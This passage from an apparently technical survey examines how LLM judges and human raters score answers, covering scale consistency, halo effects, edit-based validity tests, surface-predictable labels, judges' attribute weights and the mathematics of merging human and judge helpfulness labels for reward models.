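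Li and colleagues had six LLM judges score items from six benchmarks on every scale. They then converted the scores to a common range and measured how well each judge's scores agreed across scales, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.949 for judging whether statements were toxic but only 0.740 for the open-ended answers in MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, the judges ranged from 0.868 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.479 for a small Mistral model. Some of this inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers set the models to produce partly random output. Still, converting a score of 4 out of 5 to 8 out of 10 is not safe for every judge.

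Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on all three scales. Their average scores agreed best with the LLM judges' average on the 0–5 scale (0.853) and least on the 0–10 scale (0.805). Li and colleagues recommend checking the scale for each task, since agreement on MT-Bench was best on the 0–10 scale. But the comparison used only 25 items from each benchmark, too few to choose a scale with much confidence.

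Agreement between people and LLM judges was low on MT-Bench (0.517, using the 0–5 scale) compared with a benchmark of sentence similarity (0.905). Yet the average gap between human and LLM scores was smaller on MT-Bench, at 8.5% of the scale compared with 10.2%. Agreement may be low partly because most answers got similar scores, as with the safety scores in MentalAlign-70k. The MT-Bench result is therefore weak evidence that people and models had different ideas of quality.

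### Judging criteria separately or together

Sunkavalli found that scoring each essay competency in a separate request roughly halved the LLM judges' halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* provides some evidence on whether separate requests also make judges agree better with people. The study mainly compared three inexpensive LLM judges with Jev, a cheaper model that picks from a fixed set of verdicts without writing any text. On seven benchmarks, including HelpSteer2, the LLM judges assessed answers one criterion at a time and later with the whole rubric in a single request. Individual accuracy figures changed between the two methods, but the study's main conclusions did not.

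One of those conclusions is that the judges agreed with each other more than with people when criteria had several score levels. On HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges, including Jev, and 0.31 between a judge and the human labels. Those figures come from the runs with separate criteria, so separating the criteria didn't prevent this gap.

This doesn't conflict with Sunkavalli's result, because agreeing with human labels is different from keeping criteria apart. HelpSteer2's annotators gave nearly the same scores for helpfulness and correctness, so a judge that distinguished the two more carefully might agree with those annotators less.

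The judges also tended to be stricter than the human raters, giving lower average scores on six of the seven benchmark samples with several score levels. The researchers note that unwritten conventions among the raters could explain this. HelpSteer2's annotators, for instance, had extra guidance on awkward cases, while the LLM judges had only the researchers' own short version of the rubric. Such an offset can matter a great deal when the test is an exact match. The three LLM judges exactly matched between 39% and 55% of the sampled HelpSteer2 labels, while a rule that ignored the answers and always gave the same scores matched 60%.

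### Changing the answer

When researchers edit an answer, they have to decide in advance which scores the edit should change. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They told language models to answer prompts either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who marked the errors in each answer. The researchers also checked a sample themselves to estimate how many errors it really contained.

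The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially when the answer sounded confident. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The crowd's factuality labels therefore partly measured tone.

But the instructions changed more than tone. The models wrote completely new answers for each instruction, and the cautious ones tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. The researchers also judged accuracy against their own annotations, which they acknowledge weren't strictly unbiased.

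Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers some answers to a different prompt. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's statements false, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that people quickly formed a bad impression of an answer and then expected it to contain errors, which would be a form of halo effect.

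Hu and colleagues used more precise edits to test LLM judges. They made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 short texts, each meant to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones alone. They used simple rules for four kinds and had GPT-4 make the rest from handwritten examples. The original texts generally scored close to 5 out of 5. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 took off for four of the 18 kinds.

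| Edit | Grammar | No contradiction of the source | Informativeness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 | 3.09 |
| Extra details that the source doesn't support | 0.41 | 1.18 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| A sentence removed | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A false statement lowered the grammar score by nearly three points, even though the definition given to GPT-3.5 excluded the text's content and meaning. This is much better evidence of a halo effect than a high correlation between grammar and accuracy would be, because the researchers changed only the facts. A few of GPT-4's edits may have introduced other problems, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop.

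GPT-3.5 also failed in the opposite way, since removing a whole sentence barely changed its score for informativeness. A judge that assigned quality labels with both flaws would lower scores for attributes that an error doesn't affect, and would barely change its scores when an answer left something out. The second flaw would be a serious problem for HelpSteer's correctness label, which depends on completeness.

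GPT-4 was better at detecting edits that should have changed a score but worse at ignoring those that shouldn't. Hu and colleagues tried to correct GPT-3.5's behaviour by telling it to consider only the given criterion, by having it list the relevant problems before scoring, and by having it check its own verdict. None of these methods helped much.

### When a verdict should stay the same and when it should change

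Chen and colleagues, whose comparison of LLM judges to a stuck thermometer appeared earlier, turn this kind of experiment into a definition of validity. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, and change its verdict when an edit changes the construct. If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and $T(x)$ is the edited text, the two measures are

$$S=P\big(J(T(x))=J(x)\big)\quad\text{for edits that preserve the construct}$$

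$$R=P\big(J(T(x))\neq J(x)\big)\quad\text{for edits that change the construct}$$

$S$ measures steadiness and $R$ measures sensitivity. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has $S=1$ and $R=0$, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has $S=0$ and $R=1$. Both judges are useless, but each averages 0.5, the same as a mediocre judge that scores 0.5 on both measures. Chen and colleagues therefore always report $S$ and $R$ together.

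A judge can also become more sensitive but less steady by changing its verdict more readily. To account for this, the researchers asked each judge for a score and applied their own cut-off to turn the scores into verdicts. They then compared the judges' sensitivity at cut-offs where every judge had a steadiness of at least 0.90.

The construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, and the researchers distinguished two ways this can happen. Suppose a study supports the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis". An edit to scope makes the claim cover more cases, for example by changing "adults with arthritis" to "adults". An edit to strength makes the claim firmer for the same cases, for example by changing "may reduce" to "reduces".

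A language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three human annotators then labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed with its intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed too little. This left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that didn't.

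An earlier version of the experiment showed why it was better to use people. In that version, a model had to confirm that each edit made the claim broader, and it rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks. Each time, its output mentioned the change but classed it as unimportant. Keeping that rule would have limited the final test to changes that a model could already recognise.

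With an average steadiness of 0.945 and sensitivity of 0.319, the seven judges were nearly six times as likely to change a verdict after a meaningful edit as after a harmless one. They did respond to the construct, then, though too rarely. The results for each type of edit were as follows:

| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Scope | 44.5% |
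| Extension to a related field | Scope | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Conditions removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Harmless | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Different formatting | Harmless | 2.9% |

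The judges were more sensitive to scope (0.383) than to strength (0.262). This was true of all seven judges, though for one the difference was only 0.003. The two groups of edits also overlap, because the judges noticed the removal of conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the scope edits. The researchers had predicted the difference, but they report that another grouping of the edits, which they tried afterwards, fits the results about as well.

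The result for hedges is the most relevant to honesty labels because UltraFeedback's honesty rubric requires a judge to notice how confident an answer sounds. These judges changed their verdicts after only about a fifth of the edits that removed a hedge. They might do better when a rubric tells them to look for words such as "probably". If they didn't, their honesty scores would measure little besides correctness.

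Steadiness was a poor guide to sensitivity among the individual judges. Llama 4 Scout was one of the two steadiest, at 0.979, but had the lowest sensitivity, at 0.093. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less steady, at 0.917, but had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561. A developer who compared these two only on whether harmless edits changed their verdicts would pick Llama 4 Scout, the worse judge.

Several features of the study could make the judges look worse than they are. The annotators compared the original and edited sentences side by side, whereas the judges graded individual sentences, which makes a small change harder to notice. The study doesn't show how well people would detect the edits under the same conditions. A judge may also have lowered its score after an edit, but not by enough to cross the cut-off. The seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current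 models might do considerably better.

The steadiness figure, however, may overstate how steady the judges are. Chen and colleagues had planned to include harmless edits that made sentences longer, but the annotators couldn't agree on whether those edits were harmless, so the figure covers only changes to formatting, formality and word order. A judge with a strong preference for long answers could still have scored well.

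The researchers also make two predictions they haven't yet tested. They expect that combining several verdicts would make judges steadier without making them more sensitive. They also expect that telling a model to be accurate would narrow the scope of its claims but strengthen their wording. The abstract presents this second prediction as a finding, although the paper lists the experiment as not done.

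### Labels that a program can predict from surface form

LLM judges often agree well with human labels, even though they miss so many changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of those labels are partly predictable without understanding the answers. They built three simple models to predict which answer in a pair the label favoured, without using the prompt. One used only the length of an answer, another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and the third used short strings of letters.

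| Label set | Origin of the labels | Correct guesses (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Set by how the pair was built | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | Set by how the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Set by how the pair was built | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, but the range comes from these four. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers instead of choices between pairs. The predictors' chance-corrected agreement with single-answer labels was only 0.068 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.300 on MT-Bench. This low agreement counts in HelpSteer2's favour and fits with the very low correlation between helpfulness and verbosity in that dataset.

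RewardBench introduced one surface cue while trying to remove another. To stop reward models from scoring well just by preferring long answers, it limited the length of the better answer in each pair. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench has a better solution, which is to include every pair in three different styles, and surface form predicts its labels only slightly better than chance.

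Agreement with predictable labels is weak evidence of validity because a judge could achieve it in more than one way. Suppose a judge matches 67% of MT-Bench's human votes. It might have understood the answers and made some mistakes, or it might have understood nothing and followed the same surface cues as the predictor. The agreement rate is the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the room that a label set leaves for a judge to show real understanding:

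$$\text{validation power}=a_{\text{human}}-a_{\text{surface}}$$

Here $a_{\text{human}}$ is the highest agreement with the labels that human raters achieve, and $a_{\text{surface}}$ is the highest that a surface predictor achieves. If the two are nearly equal, we can't tell from even a very high agreement rate whether the judge is measuring the construct.

This argument is weaker against judges that do much better than the predictors. All the judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched at least 79% of MT-Bench's expert choices, compared with 67% for the best predictor. The two figures come from slightly different sets of pairs, but the predictors' simple cues can't plausibly account for all of the judges' agreement with experts. The rest might still come from another undesirable cue, such as a confident tone.

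Predictable labels can still be right. People may prefer longer answers because they contain more of what they need, and Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether this explains the MT-Bench result. Their predictor based on strings of three to five letters also used some of the content, because those strings include short words and parts of longer ones.

The researchers also tested whether surface cues carry over from one dataset to another. They could check only 2 of the 20 combinations, because the other datasets lacked matching label categories. In both, a predictor trained on one dataset did much worse on the other, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.157 and 0.109. A developer who merges datasets may therefore be combining labels that correlate with different surface features.

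### Testing definitions of helpfulness with edited answers

This experiment would be harder to repeat for helpfulness. People can usually agree on whether "all patients" claims more than "some patients", but an edit that makes an answer more helpful to one user may make it less helpful to another. Chen and colleagues point out that even whether an edit counts as harmless or meaningful depends on the criterion. For example, more formal wording should affect a score for tone but not one for correctness.

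Labels with the same name can also change in opposite directions after the same edit. In the pop-song example, adding a few sentences to the answer "No" should lower its helpfulness under HelpSteer2's guidelines but could well raise it under UltraFeedback's rubric.

A researcher could use edits like this to test whether raters follow a label's definition or only its name. The same raters would score both versions of the answer under both rubrics. Let $\Delta_H$ be the change in a rater's score after the edit under HelpSteer2's rubric, and $\Delta_U$ the change under UltraFeedback's. If a rater follows the definitions, $\Delta_H$ should be negative and $\Delta_U$ positive. If the rater relies on a personal idea of helpfulness, both scores should move in the same direction. This design avoids the main problem with changing only the rubric, because the researcher specifies in advance how scores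 should respond to the new definition.

If a crowd, a group of experts and an LLM judge all took part, the results would also show whether their ratings become more similar when they use the same rubric. The test works best for edits that should clearly affect scores differently under different rubrics. An edit that adds a factual error is less suitable because HelpSteer2's helpfulness levels don't mention accuracy, so under that rubric the experiment would measure how much weight the raters themselves give accuracy.

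## What drives each source's overall verdicts

Researchers can also estimate, without editing any answers, how much weight a rater gives to accuracy. They collect the rater's overall verdicts on many pairs of answers, separately establish which answer in each pair is more accurate, longer or clearer, and fit the weights that best predict the verdicts. This method is especially useful for helpfulness, because a rubric that defines it as overall quality lets the rater decide the weights.

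### Estimating weights from verdicts

The usual model resembles the formula for training reward models on pairwise choices, but it predicts the winner from differences in attributes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1d_1+w_2d_2+\dots)}}$$

Here $d_1$ is 1 if answer A has more of the first attribute, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if neither clearly does. The weight $w_1$ measures how strongly that attribute predicts the verdict, and $b$ allows for a general leaning towards A or B. Other things equal, changing $d_1$ from −1 to 1 multiplies the odds that A wins by $e^{2w_1}$.

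Suppose answer A is more accurate and answer B is more concise. A judge that gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and conciseness a weight of 0.3 picks A 62% of the time. A judge with those weights reversed sees the same differences but picks A only 38% of the time. A third judge has the same weights as the first but thinks B is more accurate, and picks A only 25% of the time. The second and third judges both tend to choose B, the second because it gives conciseness more weight and the third because it judges accuracy differently.

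Verdicts alone often can't show which attribute mattered. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes, but nothing in a statistical model rules out a preference for names early in the alphabet. The same problem arises when the more accurate answer is nearly always the more complete one too. The weights a model gives to attributes also only describe a rater's choices, and the rater may not have made those choices by weighing attributes.

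### Judges that agree on attributes but not on winners

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study why LLM judges disagree. The study covered 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, including HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MT-Bench. Each of 21 judges picked the better answer in every pair and, in separate requests, compared the two answers on 87 attributes, from factual accuracy to humour. Each judge got every attribute question twice, with the two answers in opposite orders, and the result counted only if the judge named the same answer both times.

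Pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of these attribute comparisons when they picked the same winner and on 85.9% when they picked opposite winners. In one example, a user asks for the best home workout routine. One answer recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer, and the other lists exercises. The judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all 19 rated the list more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reading on insight rated the cautious answer more insightful.

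These figures leave out two small models that chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time when comparing attributes. The figures for single attributes include all 21 judges:

| Attribute | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement when judges picked opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Completeness | 91.1% | 81.9% |
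| Instruction adherence | 88.3% | 74.6% |
| Final-answer correctness | 88.1% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 83.0% | 64.2% |
| Calibration | 83.8% | 62.4% |

Judges that disagreed about the winner agreed about length as often as other judges did, but they agreed about correctness much less often. Their 66.0% agreement on correctness is fairly low, since chance agreement is about 50%. This is most likely because correctness strongly influences verdicts, so judges that disagree about it tend to pick different winners. A halo effect could produce the same pattern if judges are more inclined to call an answer correct when they like it. Using separate requests probably reduced this effect without removing it.

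The judges usually agreed on which answer expressed more uncertainty, but not on which was better calibrated, presumably because calibration also depends on whether the answer is right. UltraFeedback's honesty scores also depend on correctness, so disagreements about correctness should affect them too.

The high agreement on hallucination is odd, since an answer with more hallucination should be less accurate. Choosing the answer judged more factually accurate matched the datasets' own labels 73.7% of the time, while choosing the one judged to have less hallucination matched them only about 55% of the time. The judges gave definite readings on different pairs for each attribute, which may explain part of the gap. But they may also have agreed about hallucination because they were responding to something easier to see than false statements.

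### How much the agreement depends on the filter

Requiring consistent readings removed most of the data. When two judges picked opposite winners, both gave a usable reading on only 22% of attribute comparisons. For final-answer correctness, using all 21 judges, the share was 9.9%. This filter didn't apply to the overall verdicts, because each judge gave its verdict only once, with the answers in one order.

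This makes the comparison between attributes and verdicts uneven. When Cao and colleagues used only the first reading of each attribute, agreement on attributes was 76.5%, almost the same as for overall verdicts (76.7%). When they counted "no clear difference" as a third possible reading, the judges agreed less about attributes (kappa 0.425) than about winners (kappa 0.491). The main result therefore holds for differences clear enough that both judges gave definite, consistent readings, but it doesn't show that judges generally perceive answers the same way.

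Seven people also rated 23 pairs. On the 21 pairs chosen because LLM judges disagreed about them, the people agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. In one pair of replies about leftover bananas, all seven said that one reply offered more ideas and the other told a better story, but three preferred one reply overall, two preferred the other, and two didn't choose. Cao and colleagues selected the pairs partly for differences that were easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three attributes per pair. The study shows that people can agree on attributes and still choose different winners, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

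### Whether judges have different priorities

Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights on two separate halves of the data to test whether its priorities were stable. After correction for the smaller samples, the reliabilities ranged from 0.911 to 0.986. The weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.609. A simulation in which every judge had the same true weights produced an average of 0.944, so estimation error can't explain most of the difference between judges. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while the newer Gemma 4 31B gave instruction adherence more weight than correctness.

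Because these differences could still come from perception, Cao and colleagues estimated the weights again, using the majority's reading of each attribute for every judge. The average correlation between judges was still only 0.575. But this method can mistake a difference in perception for a difference in priorities. If a judge bases its verdicts only on accuracy but often disagrees with the majority about which answer is accurate, its verdicts will follow the majority's accuracy readings only loosely, and the estimated weight for accuracy will be low.

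Two other tests suggest that a judge's readings and weights both matter. The model predicted a judge's verdicts with 82.2% accuracy from the judge's own readings and weights. Using another judge's weights lowered this to 79.9%, and using different readings lowered it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues warn against treating these drops as measures of relative importance, since replacing millions of readings is a much bigger change than replacing one set of 87 weights.

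They also looked at cases where two judges gave definite readings on the same 20 or more attributes and agreed on all of them. These judges picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Weighting every case equally, about 15% of the disagreements over winners occurred without any conflict in the readings. Different priorities could explain these, but so could random error or a quality outside the 87 attributes. The other 85% can't all be attributed to differences in perception, because a conflict over a minor attribute may not have affected the verdict.

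### Relearning the weights

If an LLM judge sees what people see but ranks it differently, new weights should bring its verdicts closer to theirs. Cao and colleagues tested this by keeping each judge's attribute readings and fitting new weights to three-quarters of each dataset's labels. On the remaining labels, average agreement rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved on average. The gains varied greatly between datasets:

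| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 65.1% | 94.4% |
| MT-Bench | 62.1% | 78.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.7% | 75.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| JudgeBench | 73.2% | 70.9% |

RM-Bench inflates the average gain. In the pairs used here from RM-Bench, the better answer was always plain and the worse one more elaborate and formatted, so the new weights could raise the score by penalising length and formatting. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

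The result for HelpSteer2 is more informative about helpfulness. New weights hardly helped, so different priorities probably don't explain much of the gap between the judges and HelpSteer2's annotators. The rest of the gap could come from noise, different perceptions, or priorities that change with the prompt, which a single set of weights can't represent. The formula might also hide a small gain from the new weights, because it discards anything a judge's original verdict captured beyond the 87 attributes.

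This loss may explain the drop on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness. Agreement for Kimi K3, one of the strongest judges, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Its original verdicts evidently identified correct answers better than a weighted sum of its attribute readings did. But reweighting doesn't always do badly on such labels. Agreement rose by 7.8 points on PPE Best-of-K, which also includes comparisons based on correctness.

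A developer might instead try to change a judge's priorities with a rubric. For four judges, Cao and colleagues picked the six attributes with the largest weights in each dataset. They either listed these attributes as criteria in the prompt or fitted new weights to the judge's existing readings of them.

| Judge | No change | Rubric with six criteria | New weights for six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
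| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% |

New weights did better than the rubric for three judges and about equally well for the fourth. The rubric was at a disadvantage because it didn't specify how much each criterion should count, though most written rubrics for helpfulness have the same gap. Two sources given the same list of criteria may therefore still prioritize them differently.

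The rubric may also have changed more than the judges' priorities, because the original attribute readings predicted the new verdicts less well than the old ones for all four judges. The judges may have perceived the answers differently with the rubric, or combined the attributes in a more complicated way. Cao and colleagues didn't repeat the attribute questions with the rubric in place, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

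### Features rewarded in one dataset and penalised in another

Cao and colleagues chose their attributes in advance, but Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for whatever features distinguished the answers in seven preference datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break the difference between two answers into a few features, and had a language model describe each feature. They used a logistic model to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

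Some features had opposite effects in different datasets:

- Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. They lowered it in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected for training a helpful and harmless assistant.
- An informal tone helped on Chatbot Arena, but had the largest negative effect of any feature tested in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that are often about contentious subjects.
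- A critical stance that stressed harms helped on Reddit, but hurt in Community Alignment, a dataset about values.

In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. The workers' instructions mentioned honesty as well as helpfulness, and they may have reasonably disliked evasive answers. But Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices might learn to avoid all uncertainty.

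The study provides little evidence about correctness, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Their features also achieved only about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so they may miss other important influences on people's choices.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences in tone using a fixed list of 40 traits. Voters on Chatbot Arena tended to choose longer, better-formatted, more confident and more factually correct answers. PRISM's annotators had similar preferences for length, confidence and factual correctness, but favoured more polite and less casual language.

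### Experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4 on the same answers

Findeis and colleagues also analysed MultiPref, where two experts, two crowdworkers and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers. They calculated each trait's "strength" by multiplying the kappa between the trait and the rater's choices by the share of pairs in which one answer had more of the trait. A positive strength means that raters tended to choose the answer with more of the trait. Strength differed most between raters for the five traits below.

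| Trait | Experts | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

All three kinds of source favoured the same traits, although individual raters often disagreed. GPT-4 Turbo's choices followed these traits most closely, and experts' choices followed them least. Findeis and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers and especially LLM judges may rely on simpler rules, such as preferring the longer answer.

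Noise could also explain the difference between experts and crowdworkers. For all five traits, the experts' average figure is between 84% and 94% of the crowdworkers' average. Extra random error in the experts' choices would shrink every figure by about the same proportion. If the experts had different priorities, we might expect some figures to shrink much more than others, or even change sign.

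Factual correctness isn't among these five traits, so its strength differed by about 0.06 at most. This doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers were equally good at recognising accurate answers, because the analysis compared everyone's choices with labels from one language model. That model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled which answer in each pair was more factually correct. If experts noticed errors that Gemini missed and chose the other answer, the analysis would count their choice as disagreement with factual correctness.

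### Separating raters from prompts and answers

A dataset's apparent priorities depend on more than its raters. Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three distributions:

$$P(\text{prompt})\times P(\text{answers}\mid\text{prompt})\times P(\text{label}\mid\text{prompt, answers})$$

The weight a model gives to a feature depends on how the people or models doing the rating judge, but also on the prompts and answers, which determine the differences raters can respond to. The prompts and answers can change the sign of a weight. Suppose a rater likes answers of about 200 words. The longer answer will usually win in a dataset where answers have 50 to 150 words, and the shorter one will usually win where they have 300 to 600. A logistic model would give length a positive weight in the first dataset and a negative weight in the second, even though the rater's taste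 is the same.

Something similar seems to have happened in Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised sustainability had a 34-point lower chance of winning. Movva and colleagues concluded from examples that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because most of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could wrongly learn to penalise sustainability everywhere.

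The way the answers are produced also affects annotators' verdicts. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions for starting conversations. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, which often differed in whether they engaged with a contentious question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers reflecting different values, so its annotators mostly chose between different kinds of content. PRISM can therefore reveal preferences about refusals that could easily go undetected in Community Alignment.

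Comparisons within one dataset provide better evidence about raters. Movva and colleagues estimated separate weights for individual annotators in Community Alignment and found that the annotators differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs and differed only in how strongly they favoured each trait.

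Different kinds of rater can still have opposite priorities. The dietitians and psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study wanted shorter, simpler answers, while GPT-4 tended to favour detail in answers to the same questions. MultiPref's general prompts may give experts less reason to differ from what most people prefer. But when two datasets differ in both their raters and their answers, opposite weights are weak evidence that the raters want different things.

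### Which labels sources could share

If sources differ only in their priorities, a developer could pool their labels for individual attributes but not their overall verdicts. A crowd and an LLM judge might agree about which answer is more accurate and which is more concise, yet disagree about which is better. A single reward head trained on both sources' verdicts would learn a compromise between their priorities. Helpfulness labels that rate overall quality, as HelpSteer2's do, would also need a separate head for each source.

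The judges' perceptions differed most on correctness, although by this reasoning it should be safer to merge because it is narrower and leaves less room for taste. Cao and colleagues sorted the 87 attributes into 14 groups, and judges that picked opposite winners agreed least on the correctness group, at 72.2% on average. Labels for length or formatting look much easier to share, but they are less useful to a developer who wants accurate answers.

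Nearly all of Cao and colleagues' evidence comes from LLM judges, which may have similar training data and blind spots. Crowds, experts and LLM judges could disagree about correctness even more than these judges did. Testing this would require all three to compare the same answers, both on each attribute and overall.

Disagreements about correctness are easier to settle than disagreements about priorities, because someone can often check whether a date or a drug dose is right, but no answer key can determine how much concision should count. A developer could therefore test each source's correctness labels on answers with known errors before merging the labels. For helpfulness, the developer would first have to decide whose priorities the model should follow.

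## The mathematics of merging two labels

If a developer merges helpfulness labels from two sources without choosing whose priorities to follow, the training formula and the sizes of the two datasets determine how much each source's priorities influence the reward model. For absolute ratings, a short calculation gives the exact result.

### What a merged reward head learns

Suppose humans and an LLM judge both rate answers for helpfulness, and one reward head learns from all the ratings. Training with squared error minimizes the average squared gap between the head's scores and the ratings.

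For a given answer $x$, let $h(x)$ be the humans' average rating, $j(x)$ the judge's average rating, and $w(x)$ the probability that a rating of this answer came from a human. If the head gives the answer a score of $f$, the expected loss, leaving out a constant for random error, is

$$w(f-h)^2+(1-w)(f-j)^2$$

The loss is lowest where its slope, $2w(f-h)+2(1-w)(f-j)$, is zero. This gives

$$f(x)=w(x)\,h(x)+(1-w(x))\,j(x),\qquad w(x)=\frac{n_h\,p_h(x)}{n_h\,p_h(x)+n_j\,p_j(x)}$$

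Here $n_h$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of human and judge ratings, and $p_h(x)$ and $p_j(x)$ are the shares of each source's ratings that are for answers like $x$. The merged score is an average of the two sources' scores, weighted by how likely each source was to have rated the answer.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. One of its examples is pooled data that people labelled by different criteria. In a merged head, the source of each rating is hidden context.

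To train the reward model ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, used about 35,000 examples from HelpSteer and 240,000 from UltraFeedback. Suppose a developer merged human and judge ratings in those numbers, and both sources had rated the same mix of answers. Then $w$ is 35,000 / 275,000, or about 0.13, for every answer. Two answers that the sources rank in opposite orders would get these scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

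| | Humans | Judge | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Answer B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Humans favor A by as much as the judge favors B, but the merged head scores B clearly higher because the judge supplied more ratings. A judge preference of just 0.04 for B would outweigh a human preference of 0.25 for A in the merged ranking. Counting each human rating about 6.9 times would give the two sources equal influence, and A and B would then tie at 0.625.

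### Offsets between sources

A constant difference in severity is less harmful than a reversed ranking. Suppose the judge's score is always the humans' score plus a constant $c$, which is negative for a harsh judge. The merged head then separates two answers, $a$ and $b$, by

$$f(a)-f(b)=h(a)-h(b)+c\,[w(b)-w(a)]$$

If both sources rated the same mix of answers, $w(a)$ equals $w(b)$, so the offset cancels and the merged head ranks the answers as both sources would. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change which one scores highest. It doesn't affect reinforcement learning in the ideal case either, according to a formula in Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of training, then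 rescales the results to sum to 1. The rescaling removes the effect of any constant added to every reward.

The offset does matter when the sources rated different kinds of answers. Suppose the judge is harsher by 0.2 and produced 90% of the ratings for answers in one style, while humans produced 90% of the ratings for another style. The offset lowers the first style's merged scores by 0.18 and the second's by only 0.02. If both sources rate an answer in the first style 0.1 higher than one in the second, its merged score would still be 0.06 lower. This could easily happen with HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, because different models wrote their answers.

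Offsets of this size do occur. In the essay audit described earlier, Sunkavalli found that LLM judges differed most in severity, with a spread of 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On English essays, the judges' spread was 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained humans differed by about 1%.

### When the prompt reveals the source

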